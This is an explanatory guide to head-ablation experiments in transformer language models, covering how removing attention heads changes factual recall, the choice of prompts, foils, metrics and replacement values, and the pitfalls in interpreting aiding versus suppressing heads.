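# Attention heads that aid or suppress factual recall: how to run and read head-removal experiments

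## What it means to remove an attention head and measure recall

A language model predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. Given "The capital of France is", a model that learned this fact in training will give "Paris" a high score. Researchers call this factual recall, which means producing a fact that is stored in the model's weights but not stated in the prompt. Attention heads are units inside the model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Researchers can study what a particular head contributes by switching it off and measuring how the prediction changes. Usually the prediction gets worse or barely changes, but sometimes the right answer's score rises relative to the other answers.

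These experiments are part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained network performs. Most of the evidence comes from open models with at most about 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The leading commercial systems are far larger, and a result about one head in a small model may not hold for them.

### From the prompt to the prediction

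Researchers often study GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, because it is small enough to test exhaustively. It is a transformer, the standard design for language models, with 12 attention heads in each of its 12 layers. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, "The capital of France is" has five tokens. The model then converts each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that encodes the token and its position.

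From then on, each position has a running vector, called the residual stream, and each component of the model adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. After the final layer of GPT-2 small, the stream at the last position is the sum of one starting vector, 144 head outputs and 12 outputs from the feed-forward blocks described below.

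A head does two separable things. It reads: for each position it computes an attention pattern, a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones that add up to one. And it writes: it passes the vectors at those positions through two matrices, the value matrix and the output matrix, and adds the weighted result to the stream. In symbols, the output of a head at position *i* is

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

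where *x<sub>j</sub>* is the stream at position *j*, *A<sub>ij</sub>* is the attention weight, and *W<sub>V</sub>* and *W<sub>O</sub>* are the value and output matrices. Training fixes both matrices. So what a head would write about "France" depends on the matrices and on what the stream holds at that token, while the attention pattern determines how much of it arrives at the last position.

After the attention heads, each layer has an MLP, a feed-forward block that transforms each position's vector separately. The MLP at the last position, "is", cannot use information from "France", even one token back, unless an attention head moves that information to "is".

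Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, followed this process in GPT-2 small with 225 prompts, made from 15 sentence templates and 15 countries. L9H8 and L10H0 (layer 9, head 8 and layer 10, head 0, counting from zero) carried most of the information about the country. Both put most of their attention on the country's name, and the more attention they gave it, the more strongly their output pointed towards that name. L9H8's matrices alone could also turn some countries into their capitals. Lv and colleagues then converted the intermediate stream at each layer into probabilities. After layer 9, the country was still more probable than the capital. The layer 10 MLP then added a vector that moved the stream away from "France" and towards "Paris", making the capital more probable.

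After the last layer, the final normalisation rescales the stream, and a matrix multiplication produces one logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1.0 to every logit does not change them.

In GPT-2 small, the last layer worked against the answer. Most of its heads attended to the first token and added common tokens such as "and" and "a", while its MLP pushed the residual stream towards an average over the vocabulary. When Lv and colleagues blocked the attention and subtracted the MLP's push, the probability of the correct capital rose from 5.53% to 25.93%. They interpret the last layer as a guard against overconfidence, because confident wrong answers are penalised heavily during training. Since they intervened on the whole layer, their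 result is little help in judging any single head, but it shows that a model can give the right answer a much lower probability than its earlier layers would support.

Models can also recall facts by routes other than this one from head to MLP. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compares model families by knocking out attention and MLP outputs layer by layer, and finds that models built on the Qwen design concentrate recall in early attention layers. Recalling a fact also normally depends on more than one component. In a small dataset, *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identifies several distinct mechanisms that are each too weak to determine the answer alone but together add up to it.

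### Taking a head out

Ablating an attention head means replacing its output with a value that carries less information about the prompt, or none. The replacement may be zero, the head's average output over a set of prompts, or its output on another prompt. The model's weights stay the same. Testing every head of GPT-2 small this way takes 144 runs through the prompt set, one for each head, plus one run of the intact model for comparison.

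The comparison needs a score. A common choice is the logit difference: the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a foil, a chosen wrong answer such as "London". A positive difference means that the model prefers the right answer to the foil, though some third token may still beat both. The effect of removing a head is then

**effect = score of the intact model − score of the ablated model**

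A head is called an aiding head if removing it lowers the score (a positive effect) and a suppressing head if removing it raises the score (a negative effect). These labels apply only to the prompts, score and replacement value used in the experiment, and they don't imply that the head has a purpose. Publications differ in the order of subtraction, so the sign of a reported effect is worth checking. The formula also assumes that a higher score is better, so anyone who measures loss has to flip the sign.

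Removing a head can make a model's wrong answer right. Suppose head A adds 3.0 to the right answer's logit, head B adds −1.5, and all other components together add 2.0, for a total of 3.5. The foil, a wrong answer used for comparison, has a logit of 4.0, which neither head affects, so the model prefers the foil. If removing head B leaves the other contributions unchanged, the right answer's logit rises to 5.0 and the model prefers it instead.

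| Model | Right answer | Foil | Logit difference | Effect of the removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.5 | 4.0 | −0.5 | |
| Without A | 0.5 | 4.0 | −3.5 | +3.0 |
| Without B | 5.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 | −1.5 |

The intact model answers the question incorrectly, but removing head B corrects the answer without any further training. If these two tokens were the only candidates, the probability of the right answer would rise from 38% to 73%.

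Real models depart from this sum in at least two ways. First, the heads and MLPs above B read a stream that B has altered, so their outputs change when B is removed. Researchers call this self-repair when the change offsets part of the damage. Second, the final normalisation divides the stream by a measure of its overall size, so removing one vector rescales every other contribution. Researchers therefore distinguish a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to a logit without passing through later components, from its total effect, which is the whole change in the score. The two effects are equal in the sum but can differ greatly in a real model.

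The calculation also assumes that B doesn't affect the foil, and the result depends on that assumption. Suppose B still lowers the right answer's logit by 1.5 but also lowers the foil's by 2.0, with the intact totals unchanged at 3.5 and 4.0. Removing B now raises the right answer to 5.0 and the foil to 6.0. The logit difference drops from −0.5 to −1.0, so the effect is +0.5. B therefore counts as an aiding head even though it lowers the logit for "Paris", because it lowers the logit for "London" more.

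### How the puzzle arose

Researchers began intervening on attention heads because attention patterns alone did not show which words mattered to a prediction. They had first assumed that a word mattered if a head put most of its weight on it. But very different attention patterns could produce the same prediction, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*.

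In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiplied each head's output by a mask, normally 1, and set one mask at a time to 0. The encoder of their English-to-French translation model, the half that processes the English sentence, had 96 self-attention heads. Removing a single head changed the translation score significantly in only 8 cases, and in four of those the score went up. The largest gain was only 0.24 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, on which the intact model scored 36.05. (Michel and colleagues subtract the intact score from the ablated one, so their 0.24 is an effect of −0.24 under the convention above.) At their significance threshold of 0.01, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 96 tests, so the four gains are probably not all noise. The effect of removing a head on one test set also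 correlated, at above 0.5, with its effect on a second set from another domain.

They then removed many heads together, starting with those that a gradient-based estimate ranked as least important. They could remove 20% of the heads from the translation model, and 40% from a BERT model they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, without a noticeable drop in score. Performance fell sharply beyond those points.

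Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, disabled heads by replacing their learned attention weights with equal weights on every token, and scores on some language tasks rose by up to 3.2 percentage points. This is milder than zeroing, since the head still outputs an average over the tokens. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, pruned 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian translation model, which lowered its score by 0.15 BLEU. This result is weaker evidence about plain removal, because they kept training the encoder while they pruned it, which gave the remaining heads a chance to compensate.

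Redundancy can explain why removing a head barely affects a model's performance, but not why removing it would improve performance. The head might push against correct outputs, add noise that happens to hurt on one test set, or do something useful on text that the test set does not contain. The 2019 experiments could not distinguish these possibilities, and none measured factual recall. More recently, *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing redundant heads cut word-for-word reproduction of memorised text by 44–94% in three models and in several cases improved general language modelling. However, that improvement was measured on the same benchmark used to identify the redundant heads. A stronger test would use held-out prompts, which play no part in choosing the heads to remove.

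*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) was the first close study of individual heads that make the right answer less likely. It examined how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification rather than factual recall. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store, and the text then breaks off just as John is handing someone a drink. The right next word is "Mary", because her name has appeared only once and John's has appeared twice. The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the score averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

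To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a matching sentence that contained three unrelated names. They let the change reach the logits only by routes that avoided other attention heads. This measures something close to a direct effect, although the change could still pass through MLPs. Replacing L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 (written 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 in their notation) greatly lowered the score. These "name movers" attend to a name and copy it to the output. Lv and colleagues later found that one of them, L10H0, also carries the names of countries.

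Replacing heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the score instead. These two heads attended to names just as the name movers did, but they lowered the logit of whichever name they attended to, which on this task was mostly the right one. Wang and colleagues also checked this outside the sentences by passing names directly through each head's value and output matrices. With the sign of the output flipped, the name was among the top five tokens 98% of the time, against 12% for an average head. They called these heads "negative name movers" and speculated that they might help the model hedge its predictions and so limit the loss when it is wrong.

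The task is not factual recall, because the answer is in the prompt, but it did show that a head can systematically lower the right answer's logit through a mechanism that researchers can read off its weights. It is harder to establish what such a mechanism is for. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined head 10.7 on ordinary web text and concluded that it mainly lowers the logits of tokens the model is about to repeat from the prompt, which improves the model's predictions overall. The same head therefore suppresses under one measure and aids under another. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) provides the case mentioned at the end of the worked sum. In three models of 160 million to 1 billion parameters, it looks for the head whose replacement most weakens the preference for the correct name over the repeated one. In each model, that head attends to the repeated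 name and lowers its logit, so it is a suppressor by what it writes but an aiding head by the effect of its removal.

If the recall score rises after a head is removed, the experiment shows that effect only for the prompts, measure and replacement value used. Saying that the head suppresses facts is a much larger claim, because it implies that the head responds to stored facts as such and would also make them less likely to be recalled on untested prompts. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) re-examines a claim with the same gap. An earlier study used conflict prompts, which state something false about a fact the model has stored, and identified heads that seemed to suppress the false statement and let the fact through. The 2025 paper found that strengthening those heads did not reliably raise factual recall. The heads may simply make repeated tokens less likely, whether the repeated statement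 is true or false.

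## Choosing the prompts and the measure of recall

Whether a head counts as aiding or suppressing recall depends on the prompts and the score, so researchers need to choose both before removing any heads. Otherwise they can keep trying combinations until some head looks interesting.

### Writing the prompts

A study can test one relation, such as country to capital, or many. Testing one relation gives tidy data but can't distinguish a head that helps with recall in general from one that only deals with countries. GPT-2 small has both kinds: Lv and colleagues found that L9H8 was active mainly on prompts about countries, while L10H0 was active across a variety of tasks, including some that the model can solve from the prompt alone. *Summing Up the Facts* describes an even narrower head in the open model Pythia-2.8B, which promotes "basketball" as the answer for basketball players but doesn't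 promote other sports for other athletes. Removing that head could therefore appear to matter a lot in a test on basketball players but very little in a test on athletes from all sports.

A template is a sentence with a gap for the subject, such as "As we all know, the capital of X is". If every prompt uses the same template, a head's effect might depend on that particular wording. Lv and colleagues used 15 templates to reduce this risk. Their 225 prompts still contain only 15 facts, so they are weaker evidence than prompts about 225 separate facts would be.

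The answer should preferably be a single token, because the model produces logits for one token at a time. For longer answers, such as some country names, *Beyond Patching* (2026) scores only the first token. This works unless the answer and the foil begin with the same token, as South Africa and South Korea do with "South". Keeping only single-token answers avoids the problem but tends to leave the more famous facts, because rare names usually split into several tokens. Models split text differently, so researchers have to recheck the answers for each model.

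A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, while a few-shot prompt puts solved examples first. One set of sports facts opens with "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf" before asking about Phil Simms. The example shows that the next word should be a sport, which usually improves the score. But it also gives heads something to copy, so removing a head may disrupt format copying rather than factual recall. Lv and colleagues tested both kinds of prompt and report the same mechanisms in each. *Summing Up the Facts* adds only the prefix "Fact:", which slightly improved performance.

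Finally, the answer may already be in the text. If "Paris" appears earlier in the prompt, a head that copies words can produce it without any stored fact. If "London" appears, a head that suppresses copying can help "Paris" win. A simple search of each prompt for the answer and the foil will catch accidental cases. (Golf is not among the three sports that the Tiger Woods set tests, so the example can't give the answer away.)

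### The main datasets

Many studies of factual recall use CounterFact, a dataset introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). According to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), it has 21,919 records compiled from an earlier collection called ParaRel and the public database Wikidata. Each record contains a subject, a relation, the true answer, a false answer, a prompt, paraphrases of the prompt and "neighbourhood" prompts about similar subjects.

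The dataset was originally built to test model editing, which changes a stored fact by altering the weights. The false answer is the one the edit is meant to install. A removal experiment can use the false answer as the foil, the paraphrases to test whether an effect persists when the prompt is reworded, and the neighbourhood prompts to test whether it extends to similar subjects.

A small model won't know every fact in CounterFact. The same project's known-facts set is smaller, with only statements that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, already completes correctly. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, instead selected 145 pairs of prompts from the project's data. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the subject, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", so the answer to one is a plausible wrong answer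 to the other. GPT-2 XL answered 49.0% of them correctly.

Capitals are the usual choice for a single relation. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) compiled 248 country–capital pairs and six alternative names. They combined the countries with the wrong cities to make 62,992 conflict prompts, each of which states a false capital and then asks for the capital. The model writes a whole sentence, and the score depends on which of the two cities appears in it. This works for capitals of any length, but it misses cases where removing a head weakens the model's preference without changing its answer. The models named one of the two cities at least 80% of the time, and the remaining answers count for neither.

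Even this set is limited by the number of countries, so a study of capitals quickly runs out of new facts for held-out prompts.

### The filtering trap

Researchers often drop the prompts that the intact model gets wrong, because removing a head can't break recall that already fails. But accuracy on the remaining prompts then starts at 100%, so removing a head can't raise it. Accuracy can only rise on the dropped prompts, where it starts at 0%.

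Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 prompts correctly. Removing a head turns 40 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right.

| Prompts scored | Intact accuracy | Accuracy after removal | Apparent role of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50% | 50% | None |
| The 500 answered correctly | 100% | 92% | Aiding |
| The 500 answered incorrectly | 0% | 8% | Suppressing |

Every row uses the same removal. Any disturbance that flips a few close decisions, in either direction, will produce this pattern. A gain in accuracy on prompts chosen because the model failed them is therefore very weak evidence of suppression.

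A looser filter leaves some room for improvement. *Summing Up the Facts* keeps a fact if the right answer is among the ten highest logits, so the share of answers in first place can still rise, although the share in the top ten is already 100%. Yu and colleagues chose their heads on 100 prompts where the model had given the memorised capital and 100 where it had repeated the false one, so answers in each half could only move away from the model's original choice. They then applied the interventions they chose to all 62,992 prompts, which removes that restriction.

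Switching to a graded measure doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose removing a head simply damages the model and draws all its logits closer together. The logit difference will fall on prompts where the right answer was ahead of the foil and rise on prompts where it was behind. A researcher who kept only the prompts the model got wrong would therefore see an improvement on this measure too. It is safest to report results for all the prompts first, then for the filtered subsets.

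### What each measure leaves out

Write $z_v$ for the logit of token $v$, with $a$ for the right answer and $f$ for the foil. The probability of the answer is

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

and its logarithm is

$$\log p(a) = z_a - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

where both sums run over the whole vocabulary. The table lists the six common measures.

| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
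| Accuracy | Share of prompts on which the answer has the highest logit | Any change that leaves the top token the same |
| Rank | The answer's place when all tokens are sorted by logit | The size of the gaps between tokens |
| Probability | $p(a)$ | Most changes when it is already near 0 or 1 |
| Log-probability | $\log p(a)$ | Which rival moved, and most gains near $p(a) = 1$ |
| Logit | $z_a$ | Everything that happens to the rivals |
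| Logit difference | $z_a - z_f$ | Every token except these two |

Accuracy and rank change in jumps, so they can miss the effect of removing a single head. Suppose five heads each add 1.0 to the logit of an answer that leads its nearest rival by 4.5. Removing any one of them leaves the answer in first place and accuracy unchanged, but removing all five would drop the answer below its rival.

Probability is a continuous measure, but the same change in a logit can shift it by very different amounts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Log-probability is better for small values, because going from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as going from 0.1 to 1. It still levels off once the answer is much more likely than the alternatives.

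Adding a constant to every logit raises the answer's raw logit without changing the prediction. Lv and colleagues and *Summing Up the Facts* correct for this by mean-centring, or subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary. The logit difference needs no correction, because anything added to both logits cancels. It also suits the structure of the model because, apart from the final normalisation, the vector that a head writes adds a fixed amount to the difference.

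A seventh measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the model's entire probability distribution before and after the removal:

$$D = \sum_v p_{\text{intact}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{intact}}(v)}{p_{\text{ablated}}(v)}$$

This measure is zero if nothing changed and positive otherwise, so it can show that a head matters, but not whether removing the head made the right answer more or less likely.

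### When the measures disagree

In a toy example with a three-token vocabulary, the right answer has a logit of 5, the foil has 4, and the word "the" has 6. Removing a head changes these logits to 4.5, 2.5 and 6.

| Measure | Intact | After removal | Apparent role of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1.0 | 2.0 | Suppressing |
| Answer's logit | 5.0 | 4.5 | Aiding |
| Answer's probability | 0.245 | 0.178 | Aiding |
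| Answer's log-probability | −1.41 | −1.73 | Aiding |
| Answer's rank | 2nd | 2nd | None |
| Accuracy on this prompt | 0 | 0 | None |

Removing the head doubles the logit difference but makes the model less likely to give the right answer. The head had been raising the logits of both the answer and the foil, but it raised the foil's more. Without the head, the answer gains on the foil, while both fall relative to "the". It would be a mistake to report only the logit difference and call the result improved recall, because that measure compares only two candidates, whereas probability depends on all tokens.

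The logit difference can also grow without any change in the order of the tokens. If a removal multiplies every logit by a constant *c*, then

$$c z_a - c z_f = c\,(z_a - z_f)$$

Multiplying the original logits of 5, 4 and 6 by *c* = 1.5 gives 7.5, 6 and 9. The logit difference rises from 1.0 to 1.5, every other gap widens by the same factor, and the ranking of the tokens stays the same. A negative difference would become more negative. Removing a head can scale the logits in roughly this way because of the final normalisation.

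Probability doesn't reliably reveal the scaling either. In this example the answer's probability falls from 0.245 to 0.175, because "the" already had a higher logit and the gap widens. But if the answer had started with the logit of 6, its probability would have risen from 0.665 to 0.786. For a set of well-known facts, logit difference, probability and log-probability could therefore all rise even though the model ranks the tokens exactly as before. One way to detect this is to compare the logit gaps between many pairs of tokens unrelated to the fact, before and after the removal. If the gaps have all grown by about the same factor, the removal has made the model more confident in general.

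### Choosing the foil

A foil makes the measure of recall more specific, and different foils test different things. For the prompt "Germany has capital city", *Summing Up the Facts* distinguishes wrong answers that fit the relation, such as "London" and "Rome", from wrong answers that fit the subject, such as "Rhine" and "BMW". It also finds heads that specialise in the relation or the subject. "Relation heads" attend to words like "capital city" and raise the logits of many cities, some more than others, in much the same pattern whichever country the prompt names.

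The choice of foil can therefore easily reverse a head's sign. Suppose a relation head adds 1.0 to "Berlin", 1.4 to "London" and nothing to "Rhine", and that removing it changes nothing else.

| Foil | Change in "Berlin" | Change in the foil | Change in logit difference | Apparent role of the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "London" | −1.0 | −1.4 | +0.4 | Suppressing |
| "Rhine" | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | Aiding |

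If "London" were the foil in every prompt, this head would look like a suppressor for any country whose capital it favours less than London. Using more prompts would only make this mistaken result look more certain.

Using several foils makes the score depend less on any one of them. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a version for grammar, where the score is the summed logits of all singular verbs minus the summed logits of all plural verbs. If the two sets differ in size, averages are better than sums, because adding the same constant to every logit would change a score based on sums.

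Another solution is to use paired prompts. *Beyond Patching* calculates the same logit difference, say "Paris" minus "Rome", on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and on one about the Colosseum. The difference should be positive on the first and negative on the second, and the score is the gap between the two values. If a head raises the "Rome" logit relative to "Paris" by the same amount on both prompts, that effect cancels out.

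However, a same-relation foil hides whatever makes the model produce a city in the first place. *Summing Up the Facts* criticises earlier work on these grounds. In the task with Mary and John, the logit difference isolates how the model picks the right name but doesn't explain why it predicts a name at all. In factual recall, a head that raises the logits of all capitals equally scores zero against a foil that is also a capital, even though the model might answer "the" without that head.

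### How much the choice changes the findings

Zhang and Nanda compared measures in activation patching experiments. They ran a model on a corrupted prompt and replaced one component's output with its output from a run on the original prompt. If the component helps recall, the right answer's score should recover. In GPT-2 XL, they restored MLP outputs five layers at a time and compared the effect at the last token of the subject's name with the effect at its middle tokens.

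| How they corrupted the subject | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped it for another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise to its vectors | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A ratio above 1 means that the last token had the larger total effect. In the second row, which position matters more depends on the measure. The influential claim that models process facts at the subject's last token looks much better supported when the measure is probability.

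Their other result concerns suppressing heads. On the task with Mary and John, they looked for heads whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. They found both negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, using either logit difference or KL divergence, but missed 11.10 using probability when they corrupted the prompts by swapping a name. The right name's probability averaged only 0.03 on the corrupted prompts. Since a probability can't fall below zero, no head could score lower than −0.03, and the threshold was already −0.027. Head 11.10 scored −0.022. With a stronger corruption, which cut the right name's probability to 0.0005, they missed both heads using probability but still found them using logit difference.

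When heads are removed from an intact run, the problem is probability's ceiling rather than this floor. If the model already gives "Paris" a probability of 0.98, removing a suppressing head can raise it by at most 0.02. Probability is therefore least sensitive to suppression on the facts the model recalls most strongly.

Zhang and Nanda, who tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, recommend the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust it most when measures disagree, though the two works share an author and the second is a guide based on experience rather than new experiments. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures, since this takes little extra work once the model has run. They also warn that the logit difference can improve because the foil's logit fell, so researchers should look at the two logits separately.

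Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined a related score called faithfulness. A circuit is a set of components that supposedly performs a task, and its faithfulness is how well the model does when researchers ablate everything else. For the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, the original score was 87% of the intact logit difference, but other reasonable methods gave scores well over 100%. The score depends partly on whether researchers average over prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose two prompts have intact logit differences of 4.0 and 0.1, which ablation changes to 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging first gives 2.0 out of 2.05, or 98%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens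 of thousands of percent. The percentage change in the answer's logit that Lv and colleagues report has the same weakness when the intact logit is close to zero.

Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit for recalling athletes' sports in Pythia-2.8B. They measured accuracy among only three sports, so guessing would give 33%. Replacing the whole model's outputs with averages gave roughly that, but replacing them with outputs from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport gave 0%, because those outputs carried the wrong sport. An accuracy of zero can therefore mean that the replacement outputs contain misleading information about the sport, rather than none.

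Later work has looked more at variation between prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the effect of individual connections in GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. If the same held for a head, 25 independent prompts would give its average effect to within about 10% (one standard error). They also ran automated searches for circuits on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. Averaged over three models and three tasks, two of the resulting circuits had in common 56% of the connections found in either one. They recommend routinely reporting this kind of variation.

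Different components on different prompts can still implement the same mechanism, though. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) changed only how common the tokens were in a copying task. They found different circuits for common and rare tokens in Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. But connections found with one group of tokens also worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Their method also distinguished between copying and memory in small transformers they had trained to use different components for each, so it could detect a real difference. Neither this study nor the one by Méloux and colleagues tested factual recall in a pretrained model, so their figures are only a rough guide to it.

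### A minimum set of measures

Four measures cover most of these problems, and all of them come from the same runs of the model:

- The average logit difference, with at least one foil that fits the relation and one that fits the subject. It registers small effects in both directions, and the second foil shows whether the sign depends on the first.
- The mean-centred logits of the answer and each foil, separately. They show whether the answer rose or the foil fell, and whether all the logits simply grew by the same factor.
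- The answer's log-probability over the full vocabulary. It includes competitors such as "the", which the logit difference ignores.
- Accuracy on all the prompts, with the number of answers that became right and the number that became wrong. It shows whether the model's output changed at all, and the two counts expose the filtering trap.

Each average needs a measure of uncertainty. Resampling whole facts, rather than individual prompts, prevents 15 wordings of one fact from counting as 15 independent results. Any ratio should keep its sign, as in *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that reports negative scores instead of rounding them up to zero. KL divergence is also useful for checking claims that removing a head doesn't change the rest of the model's behaviour.

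If removing a head raises the logit difference but not the log-probability or accuracy, the researcher should report that the removal widened the gap between two tokens. To claim better recall, the researcher needs to show that the right answer became more likely relative to the whole vocabulary.

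## Choosing what replaces the removed head

Removing a head always means replacing its output, because even omitting it amounts to adding a vector of zeros. Zero is not a neutral choice, since training adjusted the later layers to work with the head's normal output. The replacement affects the size of a head's measured effect and sometimes its sign, so the same head can count as suppressing recall under one method and aiding it under another.

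### Six interventions on one head

$h(x)$ is the vector that a head adds at the last position on prompt $x$, and $\bar h$ is the average of this vector over a reference set of prompts.

| Method | What stands in for $h(x)$ | What it removes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | The whole output | What would the model predict if the head wrote nothing? |
| Mean ablation | $\bar h$ | Whatever sets this prompt apart from the average | Does the head's response to this prompt matter? |
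| Resample ablation | $h(x')$, from another prompt $x'$ | The same, while adding information about $x'$ | What would the model predict if the head had read another prompt? |
| Optimal ablation | $a^*$, the constant that does the least damage | Everything specific to this prompt | How well can the model do with a fixed vector here? |
| Scaling | $\alpha\,h(x)$ | A fraction $1-\alpha$ of the output | How does the score change with the head's strength? |
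| Blocking attention | The output without chosen tokens | What the head reads from those tokens | Which tokens does the effect come from? |

To block attention to a set of tokens *B*, the researcher drops those tokens and rescales the remaining attention weights so that they still add up to one:

$$\tilde h_i = W_O \sum_{j \notin B} \frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_{k \notin B} A_{ik}}\, W_V x_j$$

The results of mean ablation depend on the reference set. If the set contains only prompts about capitals, the average still includes whatever the head does on all of them, such as making city names more likely. Ablating a relation head that promotes cities regardless of the country would change little, so the head would seem unimportant. Averaging over ordinary web text would remove most of this shared effect.

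The result of resampling depends on the donor, the prompt that supplies the replacement. A random donor changes both the subject and the relation. A matched donor, such as "The Colosseum is in" for "The Eiffel Tower is in", changes only the subject. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the matched version counterfactual ablation and class it as partial, because the replacement still carries some information about the original prompt. Either kind of donor can also push the model towards a wrong answer, such as "Rome" with the Colosseum donor.

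The replacement is easy to write in the wrong place. GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads end to end, 64 numbers each, and multiplies all 768 by one output matrix. That multiplication mixes the heads together, so each head has its own slice only beforehand. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a 64-number slice after the multiplication, and compared it with the correct method on a task in which GPT-2 small completes a repeated sequence of four words. The effects of the 144 heads were almost uncorrelated between the two methods (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Checking that the head's slice of the matrix's input is zero, and that the rest of that input is unchanged, catches the mistake.

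### How the sign can flip

Suppose a head writes −0.8 along the answer direction on average, meaning that its output directly lowers the answer's logit by 0.8. On one particular prompt it writes −0.5. If no other component responds, the effect of a replacement is the head's own contribution minus the replacement's:

- Zero ablation: −0.5 − 0 = −0.5. The answer's logit rises by 0.5, so the head looks suppressing.
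- Mean ablation: −0.5 − (−0.8) = +0.3. The answer's logit falls by 0.3, so the head looks aiding.

Both results are correct. The head lowers the answer's score on this prompt, so zero ablation raises it. But the head lowers the score less here than it does on average, so replacing its output with its average output makes the answer less likely. Zero ablation measures the head's whole contribution, while mean ablation measures how far that contribution departs from its average.

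When a head puts most of its attention on the first token, zero ablation is likely to remove an average output that has little to do with the prompt, along with everything else the head writes. A token's vector can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the first token's vector is the same in every prompt that begins with the same token. A head that attends almost entirely to it therefore writes nearly the same vector each time. If that vector is close to zero, zero and mean ablation nearly agree. Lv and colleagues found that most heads in the last layer of GPT-2 small attend mostly to the first token.

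The figures above could arise in this way. Say the head writes −0.8 when all its attention is on the first token, as it is on most text, and would write +0.4 if all its attention were on "France". On the prompt about France, it moves a quarter of its attention to the country:

$$0.75 \times (-0.8) + 0.25 \times 0.4 = -0.5$$

| Intervention | Head's contribution afterwards | Change in the answer's logit | Apparent role |
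|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | | |
| Zero ablation | 0 | +0.5 | Suppressing |
| Scaling by one half | −0.25 | +0.25 | Suppressing |
| Mean ablation | −0.8 | −0.3 | Aiding |
| Blocking attention to "France" | −0.8 | −0.3 | Aiding |

Blocking attention to "France" gives the same result as mean ablation because it sends all the head's attention back to the first token. The information the head reads from the country raises the answer's score, but the vector it writes when it attends only to the first token lowers that score. A researcher who tried only zero ablation might report that the head suppresses facts, even though the part of its output that lowers the score doesn't depend on the country.

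On a single prompt, resampling can make the head appear to either aid or suppress recall, depending on the donor. The head appears to aid recall if it writes −0.8 on the donor, but to suppress recall if it writes −0.2. Researchers therefore need to average over many donors.

If every prompt has the same answer and foil, and the replacement is the head's average output over those same prompts, the effects of mean ablation average to zero whatever the head writes. For example, if the head writes −0.5, −0.8 and −1.1 on three such prompts, the replacement is −0.8 and the effects are +0.3, 0 and −0.3. With varied answers, the answer direction changes from prompt to prompt, and the average effect shows whether the head's output changes with the right answer. Mean ablation therefore needs either a test set with varied answers or a reference set separate from the scored prompts.

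### Vectors that later layers never met in training

In the example, the rest of the model stayed the same. In a real model, later layers may receive a combination of vectors that never occurred in training, called an off-distribution input. The resulting damage may be due more to this unfamiliar input than to the loss of the head.

Every replacement method risks giving later layers abnormal input, and zeroing is the most obvious case. Kadem and Zheng note that mean ablation only partly solves this problem, since the average of many outputs need not resemble any single one. Resampling uses a vector the head really produces, but that vector may conflict with the rest of the residual stream. For example, if one head carries "Italy" while the others carry "France", later layers receive contradictory information.

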